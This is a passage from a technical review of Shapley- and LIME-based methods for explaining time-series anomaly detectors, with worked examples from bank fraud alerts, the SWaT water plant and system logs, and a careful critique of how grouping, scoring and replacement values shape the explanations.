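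Neither explanation shows which feature of which event mattered. Explaining every cell separately would need $2^{ld}$ coalitions, so TimeSHAP groups the cells. It first computes the row and column explanations and keeps the features and events whose share exceeds a threshold, which Bento and colleagues set at 0.1. Each cell where an important row crosses an important column becomes a unit. The rest of each important row or column forms its own unit, and two more units hold the oldest events and everything left over. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with 60 events of 10 features. If three features and two events are important, the 600 cells reduce to $3\times2+3+2+2=13$ units, few enough to score all 8,192 coalitions.

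They assume, without proof, that the important cells lie at these crossings. A cell could be missed if its feature pushed the score up in one event and down in another, because the row's total would then be small.

### Pruning old events

The median bank history that Bento and colleagues explained had 138.5 events, which gives roughly $2^{139}$ possible coalitions, and they sampled at most 32,000 of them. Most of the events were probably irrelevant to the alert, so TimeSHAP is designed to group the older ones together before explaining the rest.

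It cuts the sequence into an older and a more recent part, treats the two parts as the only units, and computes the older part's exact Shapley value from four coalitions:

$$w_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\Big(\big[v(\text{old})-v(\text{none})\big]+\big[v(\text{all})-v(\text{recent})\big]\Big).$$

The first cut leaves only the newest event in the recent part. TimeSHAP then moves the cut back one event at a time until the absolute value of $w_{\text{old}}$ falls below a chosen tolerance, and groups all events before the cut into one unit. Two of the four scores are the same for every cut, so a sequence of 139 events needs fewer than 300 model runs, compared with 32,000.

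Bento and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen alerts from their GRU fraud detector, which they built on about 20 million events. With 32,000 coalitions, TimeSHAP can compute exact values for sequences of up to about 15 units. The last row of the table gives the relative standard deviation over ten runs, which is the standard deviation of the Shapley values divided by their mean.

| Tolerance | No pruning | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
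|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of units | 138.5 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10% | 27.3% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose a pruning tolerance of 0.025 as a compromise between detail and reliability. Even at that tolerance, the typical spread between runs is about as large as the values themselves. Events with shares near zero may account for much of this relative spread, since dividing by a tiny mean inflates it. Pruning also barely reduces the number of units for some accounts, and the longest sequence still had 1,130.

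The stopping rule depends only on the combined effect of the older events. If one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their joint value can be close to zero, and TimeSHAP would group them even though each has a large effect. Bento and colleagues plotted the joint value for two alerts and found that it dropped steeply as the cut moved back, which supports the rule for ordinary cases but doesn't rule out cancellation.

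### What TimeSHAP found in the fraud model

On average, the newest event accounted for 41% of an alert's score. An explanation that altered only that event would have attributed 100% of the score to it. Most of the other 59% came from the four events before it. Events further back contributed about zero on average, although a noticeable number of accounts had an important event between five and twenty steps back.

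The newest event can contribute far less to an alert than earlier ones. In one example, the account had 286 events and a score of 0.84, and pruning left 9 recent events to explain. An enrolment (a change to the account's settings, such as a new password) four events before the alert had an attribution of 0.48. The login after it had 0.049, and the next two transactions had 0.089 and 0.24. The newest transaction had only 0.001, apparently because the network had already classified the account as compromised. KernelSHAP with a frozen memory would have had almost no score to divide among that transaction's features.

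Fraud analysts know enrolment, login and transaction as a typical takeover pattern, and Bento and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network had learned it. But the enrolment's share was about ten times the login's, whereas a network that responded only to the complete pattern would give all three events equal shares, as in the made-up fraud example. The network may have relied on the enrolment in other ways too. The replacement values could also explain the difference, because about 70% of all events are logins, so the average event that replaces a removed login may look much like a login.

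The feature explanations helped the team find a fault in the model. The client's age had one of the largest average shares, so the team suspected that the model treated age groups differently. A later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

The TimeSHAP software of Bento and colleagues still runs on current versions of Python. It can save and reuse the network's internal state, which they strongly recommend for speed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive-care records with missing entries and a prediction at every time step.

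### Why a group's value is not the sum of its members' values

In the fraud example, the password change and the login get 4 points each, 8 in total, when every event is its own unit. When they are grouped into a single unit, the memory, they get 6. Both results are exact Shapley values for the same detector and alert. They differ because the 12 points that depend on all three events are split equally among the units, so the two older events get 8 of those points when there are three units and 6 when there are two.

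The same arithmetic holds for larger groups. Suppose some number of points depends on every cell in a set being present. If each cell is a unit, the cells share the credit equally, so a sensor's summed share is proportional to the number of its cells in the set. Treating each sensor as a unit instead gives all the sensors involved equal shares, regardless of how many cells each contributes. For a pattern made of ten readings from a level sensor and one from a valve, summing gives the level sensor 10/11 of the credit and the valve 1/11, while grouping gives each of them half.

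Grouping first is preferable if the operator wants to compare devices, because a device then doesn't receive credit merely for contributing more cells. But group values answer a different question from cell values and are not a correction to them. Grouping first and summing cell values afterwards give the same result when the score is additive or when every interaction stays inside one group, so a large difference between exact values would point to interactions across groups.

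### ShaTS on the water plant

ShaTS, the variant of SHAP that Franco de la Peña and colleagues developed for the SWaT classifier, computes Shapley values for groups directly. Users can group the 690 cells to suit their question. Grouping by instant gives 10 units, one for each second of the window, and helps locate the start or end of an attack. Grouping by device gives 44 units, each containing all ten readings of a sensor or all the zero-one columns of a valve. Grouping by process gives 6 units, one for each stage of the plant.

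ShaTS estimates each group's value by sampling coalitions of different sizes and averaging how much the group adds to them. It fills removed groups with values from 500 stored windows and averages the resulting scores. As a baseline, Franco de la Peña and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on all 690 cells with the same stored windows, then added up the cell values.

The test of explanation timing used nine attacks whose start or end fell within the test data. As the window slid past the end of an attack, ShaTS assigned steadily more importance to the window's earliest seconds, the only ones that still contained attack readings. In the last window that raised an alert, only the first second had a significant share of the importance. The summed KernelSHAP values showed this shift less clearly.

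They then checked which device and which stage each method ranked first for each of the 21 attacks the classifier detected. They report that ShaTS ranked the attacked device first in 14 cases, against 6 for KernelSHAP, and the right stage first in 19 cases, against 8. Their attack-by-attack results support the stage figures, but counting only exact first-place matches gives 13 and 5 for devices. The gap is large either way. KernelSHAP's 8 correct stages is a weak result, because picking one of the six stages at random would be right about 4.5 times, given that some attacks hit two stages.

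The two methods also differed in how concentrated their attributions were. In attack 19, which targeted the analyser AIT504, ShaTS assigned 91.7% of the attribution to that device. KernelSHAP assigned it 17.8% and ranked another analyser first with 17.9%.

ShaTS was also faster. Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained detectors with windows of 2 to 60 seconds and explained them with 2,000 coalitions and 40 stored windows. As the windows grew longer, KernelSHAP soon needed more than a second per window, which is too slow for a plant that logs data every second. ShaTS took nearly the same time at every window length, because a longer window puts more cells into each group but leaves the number of groups at 44. For a 60-second window, KernelSHAP had to estimate attributions for $60\times69=4{,}140$ units from only 2,000 coalitions.

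### Whether the comparison was fair

In the accuracy test, KernelSHAP used 3,428 coalitions for 690 units, or about five per unit, while ShaTS used at least twenty per group. The cell values were therefore probably much noisier, so the result doesn't show whether grouping first gives a better answer in principle or only makes the values easier to estimate by sampling.

Attack 19 suggests that the second cause, estimation error, was important. If AIT504's 91.7% share of the credit as a group is accurate, the score depended on little else, and exact values for the sensor's individual cells should add up to roughly the same share. The 17.8% total then looks more like estimation error than a different but equally valid division of the credit. Running KernelSHAP on the same 44 groups, as TimeSHAP does with events, would have separated the two causes.

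A default setting in the SHAP software may have added to the error. According to the documentation, a feature-selection step sets some units' values to zero before the final fit. Up to version 0.46, if the sample covered less than 20% of all coalitions, this step by default used Akaike's information criterion, which keeps a coefficient only if it improves the fit enough. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used version 0.46.0 and don't report changing the setting, so this rule probably applied. It could drop ten weak cells from the same sensor even if they mattered together. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been to keep only ten units. Repeating the comparison with current software and default settings would therefore give no credit to at least 680 of the 690 cells, making the baseline even weaker.

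The stored windows are less of a concern. About 60 of the 500 (12.1%) came from attacks, matching the proportion in the full data. If the classifier detects these attacks, the empty coalition scores about 0.12 instead of nearly 0, which leaves 0.88 to divide for an alert with a probability of 1. Devices under attack in many of those windows may get slightly too little credit. But both methods used the same windows, so this can't easily explain a gap of 19 to 8.

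It is unclear how well the results would carry over to new attacks. Franco de la Peña and colleagues cut the recording into blocks of 1,000 seconds and took the test data from the end of each block, so the classifier had probably trained on earlier parts of many of the attacks it was tested on. A network may well base its score more on the attacked device when it has trained on part of the attack than when the attack is new.

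### Dividing time into segments

A long sensor trace has no natural boundaries, unlike devices and bank events. LEFTIST, an early version of LIME for time series, cuts the trace into equal segments. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) notes that fixed segments can combine conflicting behaviour in one segment or split a uniform stretch across several.

A segment boundary that splits a pattern can make LIME understate the pattern's effect. When perturbed samples are weighted equally, LIME gives each of the pattern's $p$ units $1/2^{p-1}$ of the effect, a share that shrinks quickly as $p$ grows. If an alert depends on ten consecutive log entries, a single segment containing them all gets the full effect. If the entries are split into two segments, each gets half. With four segments, each gets an eighth, so half of the effect is missing from the explanation. Shapley values also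 divide the effect among more units, but they still add up to the full effect.

*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) uses the data to set the borders between segments. One method compares each short stretch with the most similar stretch elsewhere in the trace and puts a border where that similarity changes abruptly. Another divides the range of values into bands and starts a new segment whenever the trace changes band. The researchers tested these methods on forecasts of air quality and traffic by replacing the top-ranked points and comparing how much the forecasts worsened with the effect of random replacements. Equal segments worked well for windows of 24 steps, and the similarity method did better for windows of 72. Schlegel and colleagues call the results preliminary. For one network that forecast traffic poorly, none of the methods seemed to work.

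The later LIMESegment also looks for changes in similarity, and replaces removed segments using the series' own background frequencies. *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) ruled out LIMESegment for data with several variables because it handles only one. *ShapeX* (2025) instead learns short characteristic shapes during training and computes Shapley values for the stretches that match them.

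WindowSHAP groups time steps in one of three ways and then runs KernelSHAP. Its stationary version uses equal segments, its sliding version moves a window along the trace, and its dynamic version keeps splitting the trace until it meets a stopping condition. *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025) simplifies the sliding version. At each window position, it treats the inside and the outside of the window as the only two units, which gives an exact Shapley value from four coalitions, as in TimeSHAP's pruning. Because each window has its own two-unit calculation, the values need not add up to the alert's score. Applied to the three fraud events one at a time, the method would give 6, 6 and 8, a total of 20 for an alert that scores 14.

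Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested all of these except TS-MULE and ShapeX on a model whose workings they knew. Each series had 200 steps and was flat except for two bursts of a sine wave. The model counted the cycles in each burst, added the two frequencies and compared the sum with a threshold, so they could write down which steps mattered and in which direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this correct answer and each attribution, where 1 is a perfect match and random attributions score about 0:

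| Method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 |
| TSHAP, sliding | 0.906 |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | 0.802 |
| LEFTIST | 0.623 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 |
| LIMESegment | 0.267 |

Overlapping windows did best here, but they spread credit to neighbouring steps that the model did not use. Fewer than half of the steps that sliding TSHAP marked as relevant were relevant. A variant that merges adjacent important windows into one region raised that share to 95%, but found 78% of the relevant steps, down from 97.5%. The methods ranked differently on real data. In a test that replaced the top-ranked steps on five public datasets, sliding TSHAP had the best average and LIMESegment the second best.

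### Does it matter where the borders are?

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight segmentation methods on five datasets with four classifiers. They conclude that the number of segments matters more than how they are placed, and that equal-length segments usually do at least as well as more elaborate methods, without extra computation. Most of the methods produced fairly similar segments. The main exception was on a star-brightness dataset with 4,767 time points, where three methods produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. For one network, these three did worse than the others in some versions of the test and better in others, so the results on this dataset don't favour a particular method either.

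Uneven segments are also hard to present accurately. If a segment of 100 steps and a segment of 5 steps both get 10 points, copying that value to every step makes the two look equally intense. Papadeas and colleagues divide each value by the segment's length, which gives 0.1 and 2 points per step and preserves the total. This improved their test scores in most cases, especially where the segments were very uneven.

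Kim and Park (2026) view data-driven borders more favourably in *GroupSegment-SHAP*. Their method first groups variables that depend on each other in the training data. Within each group, it then places borders where the distribution of values changes, so different groups can have different segments. On electricity-transformer data, these borders scored 25.86 in a deletion test, which measures how much the prediction suffers when the top-ranked cells are removed. The same number of segments of equal length scored 23.25.

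Another result from the same experiment reduces the apparent disagreement with Papadeas and colleagues. When Kim and Park gave each variable its own units instead of grouping the variables, equal segments scored 20.79 and data-driven segments only 18.15. On this dataset, then, data-driven segments helped only when variables were also grouped. Kim and Park also report better recovery of known patterns in artificial data, but they built those patterns from groups of variables over particular intervals and acknowledge that this may favour their method. They left ShaTS out of the comparison because it needs experts to define the groups.

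All these segmentation studies used classifiers or forecasting models, not anomaly detectors. This matters when groups are learned from normal data, because a level sensor and a pump that normally move together would probably end up in the same group. An attack that falsifies the level reading breaks that relationship, but the explanation would give the two devices a single score, and the operator would still have to find out which one was wrong. Grouping by device avoids this problem in a plant with a known layout.

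### What grouping loses

A group's value doesn't show how each member contributed. If ShaTS gives most of the credit to LIT301, the operator knows which sensor to check but not whether the network reacted to a sudden jump, a slow rise or a single odd reading. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel, so a valve position that strongly raises the score early in the window and strongly lowers it later may get almost no credit.

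Running ShaTS twice, once by device and once by instant, recovers only part of the detail. The operator may learn that LIT301, AIT504, and the second and ninth seconds matter, but not which device mattered at which second. TimeSHAP's cell groups can show this if the important cells lie where its important rows and columns cross.

An interaction inside one group is counted whole in that group's value. An interaction that spans several groups is harder to recover because it is split among them, and the split depends on where the borders lie. For example, the password change gets 4 points when each of the three fraud events is its own group, but 6 when the login and the transfer form one group.

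For attack 34 on SWaT, which targeted the stage-one pump P101, ShaTS gave conflicting explanations depending on the grouping. With devices as units, it correctly ranked P101 first, though with only 9.1% of the attribution. With stages as units, it gave 41.2% to stage four and didn't place stage one in the top three, so an operator who looked only at the stages would have started in the wrong part of the plant.

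## Which score is explained and what replaces a removed input

After choosing the units, an engineer must decide which of the detector's numbers LIME and SHAP will use as the score $v(z)$ for every coalition, and which values will replace the removed units. The finished explanation rarely includes either choice, but both can change which sensor ranks first.

### The forecast and its error

With a prediction detector, it is easiest to give the explanation software the network itself, which the software then explains by attributing the forecast to the inputs. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that explaining the forecast gives no information about the error. They study regression, where a model $f$ predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ and an anomaly is a large gap between $f(x)$ and the observed $y$. One of their cases is a commercial tool that predicts an office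 building's energy use from the weather and the time. They call LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients "deviation-agnostic" because all three ignore the gap.

Suppose a network forecasts a building's energy use as $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is the temperature, $x_2$ is the humidity, and every quantity is a difference from its average. On a day with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the forecast is 7. With averages as replacement values, SHAP and an unpenalised LIME both attribute 6 to the temperature and 1 to the humidity. These attributions are the same whether the building then uses 7, which matches the forecast, or 2 or 12, which are 5 below and 5 above it.

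Explaining $f(x)-y$ instead doesn't help, because $y$ is the same in every coalition. Shapley values average differences between two scores, so $y$ cancels. In LIME's fit, only the intercept $\phi_0$ changes. Integrated gradients depend only on how the function changes with $x$, which subtracting a constant doesn't affect. Idé and Abe illustrated this with a wave-shaped function of two inputs and two test points that had the same inputs but different observed values, $+1$ and $-1$. Each of the three methods gave both points the same attribution.

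### Squaring the error

The detectors described so far use squared errors, and the proof doesn't cover those, because $(f(x)-y)^2$ is not $f(x)$ plus a constant. For the building, with $y$ held at its observed value while the inputs change, the Shapley values are:

| Observed use | Forecast error | Shares of $f$ or $f-y$ | Shares of $(f-y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 6 and 1 | −42 and −7 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 and 1 | 18 and 3 |
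| 12 | −5 | 6 and 1 | −102 and −17 |

For an observed use of 2, the scores of the four coalitions are 4 with neither input, 16 with the temperature alone, 1 with the humidity alone and 25 with both. The temperature's Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac12[(16-4)+(25-1)]=18$.

The shares now depend on the observed value, but the temperature still gets six times as much as the humidity in every row. This is no accident. If the forecast is linear and each input has a single replacement value, the Shapley values of the squared error work out to

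$$\phi_j=a_j\Big[\big(f(x)-y\big)+\big(f(x^0)-y\big)\Big],$$

where $a_j$ is the input's share of the forecast and $x^0$ is the input with everything replaced. The bracket is the same for all inputs. It adds the actual error to the error that the network would have made on an average day. Squaring can therefore reverse the signs and rescale the shares, but it can't change their order. At an observed use of 3.5 the two errors cancel and both shares are zero, although the squared error is 12.25.

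The inputs have negative shares in the table because they brought the forecast closer to the true value. With the empty coalition, the forecast is 0 for a building that uses 12, which gives a squared error of 144, compared with 25 for the alert itself. An operator who expects positive shares to mark the cause of an alert will find none in this table.

Most forecasting detectors average the squared errors of many sensors. Each sensor then has its own bracket, which is usually larger where the forecast is badly wrong, so the observed values can change the ranking of the inputs. But a sensor that the network forecast perfectly still contributes through the second term.

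For an autoencoder, the argument fails at an earlier step. The network's target is its own input, so replacing a reading changes both the output and the value it has to match. Suppose a sensor reads 10 and the network reconstructs it as 2, a squared error of 64. If the replacement value is 1 and the network reconstructs that accurately, the error nearly disappears, and the explanation attributes most of the error to that sensor. An explanation of the total reconstruction error is therefore sensitive to the deviation. A classifier has no observed target, and Idé and Abe explicitly exclude classification and unsupervised detection from their claim.

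### Likelihood compensation

Idé and Abe's alternative is likelihood compensation, which Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, introduced. They objected that LIME treats the model as always right, since the observed $y$ plays no part in its fit. Their method looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would have made the observed value unsurprising. For a single alert, it minimises

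$$\frac{\big[y-f(x+\delta)\big]^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\delta_j^2+\nu\sum_j|\delta_j|.$$

The first term is small when the corrected forecast matches the observation. It counts for less where $\sigma^2$, the usual variance of the forecast error near that input, is large. The other two terms keep the correction small, and the last one also sets weak corrections to exactly zero. The method uses the correction $\delta$ as the attribution.

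For the building that used 2 instead of 7, with very light penalties and $\nu=0$, the corrections are $-2$ for temperature and $-1$ for humidity, because $2(3-2)+(1-1)=2$. For an observed use of 12 they are $+2$ and $+1$, and for 7 both are zero. An engineer can read the first result as consumption that looks like that of a cooler, drier day. Idé and Abe give a similar reading of an outlier in Californian housing data, where the largest correction raised the median income because it was a little too low for the price of the houses. The average household size in the same district was far above normal, so a ranking by distance from the average would have put it near the top. All the methods that query the model gave it almost no weight, because household size has little to do with house prices.

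Likelihood compensation needs only black-box access and no training data, but it estimates gradients by making many small changes to each input. It also requires continuous inputs, which rules out log keys. More seriously for a water plant, it assumes that the observed value is roughly right. Idé and Abe acknowledge that if the error in $y$ goes far beyond the expected range, the attribution problem is ill-posed for any method. An attacker who falsifies a level sensor creates such an error, and when the false level is the value being forecast, likelihood compensation adjusts the other readings until they fit it.

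Idé and Abe compared explanation methods on five outliers from each of three public datasets, using their own method, likelihood compensation, as the reference. They measured how much each method's top quarter of inputs overlapped with the reference's, ignoring signs. The average overlap was 0.80 to 1.00 for LIME, 0.67 to 0.80 for Shapley values, and 0.20 to 0.30 for simple distance from the average. Overlap with this reference does not establish that an explanation is correct. Still, for an operator who only wants a list of inputs to check, explaining the forecast often gives much the same list. It is less useful for someone who needs to know whether a reading was too high or too low.

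### An autoencoder, one feature at a time

An autoencoder's total error combines errors from features that it reconstructed badly for different reasons. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain the features one at a time. Their method selects the features with the largest reconstruction errors, enough to account for a chosen percentage of the total. For each selected feature, it runs KernelSHAP on the network's reconstructed value and records how much every other feature contributes to that value.

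The method then compares the reconstructed value with the true one. If the true value is higher, features with negative shares pushed the reconstruction further from it and are listed as contributing to the anomaly, while those with positive shares pushed the reconstruction closer and are listed as offsetting it. If the true value is lower, features with positive shares contribute and those with negative shares offset. The expert gets a table with one row per badly reconstructed feature, with contributing features in red and offsetting features in blue.

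Antwarg and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up prescription for a large quantity of painkillers. The patient is thirty and has no other illnesses, but was recently in a car accident. If the network reconstructs a much smaller quantity, one would expect the patient's age and good health to appear in red, because they suggest a small prescription, and the accident to appear in blue. This explanation is more informative than the error alone, which only identifies the quantity as unusual.

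Because KernelSHAP explains the reconstructed value here, Idé and Abe's criticism applies to the size of each share. The method uses the true value only to pick the features to explain and to sort the shares by sign. For the building that used 12, it would list both inputs as offsetting and none as contributing, because both raised the forecast towards the true value. The shares can also all be close to zero, however extreme the prescription. This happens when the other features don't indicate an unusual quantity, so the reconstruction is close to average.

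### Searching for a normal version of the alert

Han and colleagues start from the view that a detector trained only on normal data has learned nothing about attacks, so an explanation should give the reason why it did not accept the window as normal. DeepAID, their method, searches for a reference: a window close to the alert that the detector would accept. For an autoencoder with threshold $t$, it looks for the window $x^*$ that minimises

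$$\lVert x^*-x\rVert_2+\lambda\lVert x^*-x\rVert_0\quad\text{while keeping the reconstruction error of }x^*\text{ below }t.$$

The first term is the reference's distance from the alert $x$, and the second is the number of changed features. DeepAID takes gradient steps towards a lower error, which requires white-box access, and stops when the error is just under the threshold. After each round, it restores the observed values of features that had little effect. The explanation is the difference between the alert and the final reference.

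Like likelihood compensation, this produces a correction instead of dividing credit among the inputs, but it works directly on the anomaly score and so doesn't need a separate target. A correction also has a drawback when several different ones would work. In the made-up fraud example, with the threshold again at 9, removing any one of the three events lowers the score from 14 to 2 or 0. A search for the smallest change could return any of them and attribute the whole alert to that one event, whereas SHAP's 4, 4 and 6 points at least show that all three contributed.

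### The last log entry or the history before it

DeepLog raises an alert when the next log key is improbable given the keys before it. The network takes only those earlier keys as input, and the next key determines which output probability the detector checks. LIME and SHAP can alter only the input, so they divide all the credit among the earlier keys, even if the next key would be strange after any history.

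Before searching for changes to the history, DeepAID checks whether small changes to it would barely raise the last entry's probability and whether the network gave a high probability to a different key. If both are true, DeepAID attributes the alert to the last entry and explains it by replacing that entry with the most probable key. Otherwise, it keeps the last entry and looks for a few changes to the history that would make that entry acceptable.

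One could also include the last entry in the SHAP explanation, treating the history and the last entry as two units and defining the score as one minus the last entry's probability. Suppose the alert scores 0.99, and the score falls to 0.05 if a typical entry replaces the last one or if typical entries replace everything. If the last entry still scores 0.99 after a typical history, SHAP assigns the full 0.94 difference to the last entry and nothing to the history. If it scores only 0.05 there, each unit gets 0.47, because the entry was improbable only in its original context. This takes two further model runs and separates the two cases, which an explanation of the history alone does not distinguish.

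Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) ran a small case study in *SoK* that shows the difference. They trained DeepLog on logs from a distributed file system on 200 machines, with 29 kinds of event and a history of ten entries. The detector had a precision of 95% and a recall of 93%. They then explained one anomalous sequence with several methods. Its history began with an entry about receiving a block of data, followed by a run of exceptions and terminating processes. The eleventh entry was another exception.

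DeepAID left the history unchanged and replaced the eleventh entry with "verification succeeded". The other methods could only rank the first ten entries, and their rankings differed. Three methods based on gradients or on DeepLIFT gave the most weight to the first entry, while LIME and SHAP gave it a negative weight. LIME ranked a terminating process highest and gave some entries no weight. Bhusal and colleagues don't specify which of the 29 output probabilities they explained, which makes the signs hard to interpret. An entry that lowers the probability of the observed exception might raise the probability of the key that the network expected.

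They showed the results to a security expert with more than ten years of experience. The expert was surprised that the opening entry ranked first, thought it should not have appeared at all, and would have chosen the terminating process. This supports LIME's ranking over that of the gradient methods, but it is one person's opinion of one sequence. The expert was also judging what looks suspicious in a log, and a network may well have relied on something else. The expert needed help reading the table and asked for confidence levels, because it was hard to choose between the methods without them.

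### Zeros, averages and stored windows

The simplest replacement value for a removed unit is zero, but its meaning depends on how the engineer scaled or encoded the data. For readings expressed as distances from their average, zero is the average. For readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is the lowest value in the training data. For a pump with one column for "on" and another for "off", two zeros describe a pump that is neither on nor off.

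Training averages, which TimeSHAP uses, avoid extreme values but can still be unrealistic. A pump that is either on or off and runs 80% of the time has an average of 0.8, a state it is never in. Idé and Abe found that their building's energy use had one peak for the day and another for the night, and the average of such data can fall in the gap between them. Averaging log keys is even worse because the keys are only labels. The average of keys 4 and 10 is key 7, which is a different event.

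Any fixed replacement value also fails to expose anomalous readings that equal it. If an attacker freezes a sensor at its average reading, replacing the frozen values with the average changes nothing, so the sensor receives no attribution, even if the detector raised the alert because the reading had stopped changing. A background set of stored windows, like the one ShaTS uses, solves this because the replacement readings vary as real ones do. However, it requires more model runs and adds some variation from the choice of windows.

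The altered window mixes the alert with one of the stored windows, so it may be unrealistic even though the stored windows are realistic.

### Two level sensors on one tank

In a simple example, two level sensors, A and B, measure the same tank. They normally agree, and the detector's score is the squared difference between their readings. An attacker raises A's reading to 10 while B correctly reads 4, so the alert's score is $(10-4)^2=36$. The background set contains two normal windows, one with both sensors at 4 and one with both at 8.

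Marginal replacement draws the missing readings from stored windows, ignoring the readings that are kept. With A kept at 10, sensor B is 4 or 8, and the average score is $(36+4)/2=20$. With B kept at 4, sensor A is 4 or 8, and the average score is $(0+16)/2=8$. The 16 comes from pairing a level of 4 with a level of 8. Each reading is normal, but one tank can't have two levels, and the detector scores the pair as an anomaly. The explanation then credits sensor B for an inconsistency that the replacement method created.

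Conditional replacement draws the missing readings from values that occur together with the remaining readings. If B stays at 4, A's replacement would be 4, and if A stays at 10, B's replacement would presumably be 10. The score is 0 in both cases.

| Replacement | Neither kept | A kept | B kept | Both kept | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 20 | 8 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
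| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 18 | 18 |

Conditional replacement avoids impossible tank states but is worse at finding the false sensor. It assigns A and B equal shares of the score, because the detector reacts only to their disagreement and either reading would be normal if the other matched it. Marginal replacement assigns A a larger share because its reading of 10 is, on average, further from the stored levels than B's reading of 4.

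Anomalies make conditional replacement harder because it has to extrapolate when a kept reading is abnormal. No normal window has A at 10, so the data can't show what B would read in that case. A common shortcut is to use the nearest normal window, here the one at 8. The score with only A kept is then 4, and the shares are 20 for A and 16 for B.

### Describing the function or respecting the data

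The argument for marginal replacement is that it describes the detector as a function. If the detector never uses a sensor, replacing that sensor's readings never changes the score, so the sensor's share is exactly zero. Conditional replacement doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a detector's score is the reading of sensor B, in standard deviations above average, and sensor A is correlated with B at 0.8. Both sensors read 2. If only A is kept, the expected score is $0.8\times2=1.6$, because a high reading of A makes a high reading of B likely. The Shapley values are 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so A gets 40% of the credit even though the detector doesn't use it. This would mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether it's safe to disconnect A.

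The case for conditional replacement is that a detector's behaviour on impossible inputs should not affect explanations of real ones. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) formally requires that two models that agree on all realistic data get the same attributions. It tests this requirement on a series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple $\delta$ of the first, $x_2=\delta x_1$. One model is $\beta x_2$, and the other adds $\gamma(x_2-\delta x_1)$, which is zero on all realistic data. KernelSHAP gave $x_1$ an attribution of 0.20 for the second model, which the paper counts as a failure.

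That may be right for a forecasting model, but for an anomaly detector the extra term could be the most important part, because it checks whether two readings still have their usual relationship. It is zero on normal data by design and becomes large when a sensor fails. Under the paper's requirement, two detectors would get the same explanation even if only one contained this check.

The paper also states a theorem that both forms of SHAP give credit to an input that affects the forecast only through a later value. The proof works for the conditional form, for the same reason that sensor A got credit above. But in the paper's own experiment, KernelSHAP with marginal replacement correctly gave such an input 0.00.

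A third option is to generate the replacements. The time-series methods FIT and WinIT train a separate network to produce plausible values for the removed readings from the remaining ones. Dynamask replaces them with a smoothed version of the same series. In the same experiments, FIT and WinIT assigned no importance to the inputs the paper considers irrelevant, but they also gave 0.00 to an input that the model did use. Dynamask gave that input 0.01, and KernelSHAP gave it 0.42. If the generator can reconstruct a removed reading from its neighbours, removing it barely changes the model's output, so a sensor that matters can look unimportant.

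An engineer debugging a detector therefore has good reason to prefer marginal replacement, and to distrust credit given to healthy sensors where sensors are strongly correlated. The choice is less clear for finding root causes. Mishra and colleagues use conditional replacement to find them on SWaT, but in the tank example conditional replacement removed the only information that distinguished the false sensor from the true one.

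### How correlation can implicate a healthy sensor

Two papers from Lehigh University analyse the same problem without replacement values, by assuming an ideal detector for every subset of sensors. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) define the score of a subset as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability density of its readings under normal conditions, so unlikely readings get high scores. They test each sensor separately and mark it as attacked if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

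If the sensors are independent, their densities multiply and their scores add. Sensor $i$ then adds the same amount, $v(i)$, to every coalition, so its Shapley value is $v(i)$. Blum and colleagues conclude that the sensor's own score localises the attack as well as the full Shapley sum does. In 20 million simulated samples for each type of attack, the two tests had identical error rates. The same proof applies to any score that is a sum of per-sensor scores. For such a detector, the thousands of model runs that SHAP may need would not improve on the individual sensor scores.

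The two tests can give different results when sensors are dependent. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second. As the attack grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the healthy first sensor approached one. The single-term test was unaffected because it uses only the first sensor's own reading.

The reason is visible in the formula for two sensors:

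$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(1)+v(1,2)-v(2)\big].$$

Suppose the first sensor reads exactly its average and the second is $z$ standard deviations too high. Leaving out constants, $v(1)=0$, $v(2)=0.5z^2$ and $v(1,2)=z^2/(2(1-0.8^2))\approx1.39z^2$. The pair is much more surprising than the second reading alone because correlated sensors should have similar readings. The Shapley value splits this increase equally between the sensors, which gives the first about $0.44z^2$ and the second about $0.94z^2$. At five standard deviations, the healthy first sensor has a Shapley value of about 11, compared with an average of 0.5 in normal operation.

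The attacked sensor still gets more than twice as much attribution as the healthy one, so an operator who works down a ranked list would check the right sensor first. The result is therefore less damaging for rankings than for systems that flag every sensor above a fixed value. This result depends on the test as much as on the Shapley value.

Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, repeat the analysis with a better detector, the logarithm of the ratio of the readings' likelihood under attack to their likelihood in normal operation. The single term is again sufficient for independent sensors. For two correlated sensors, where only the first can be attacked, they claim the Shapley test is better when the correlation is close to $+1$ and worse when close to $-1$.

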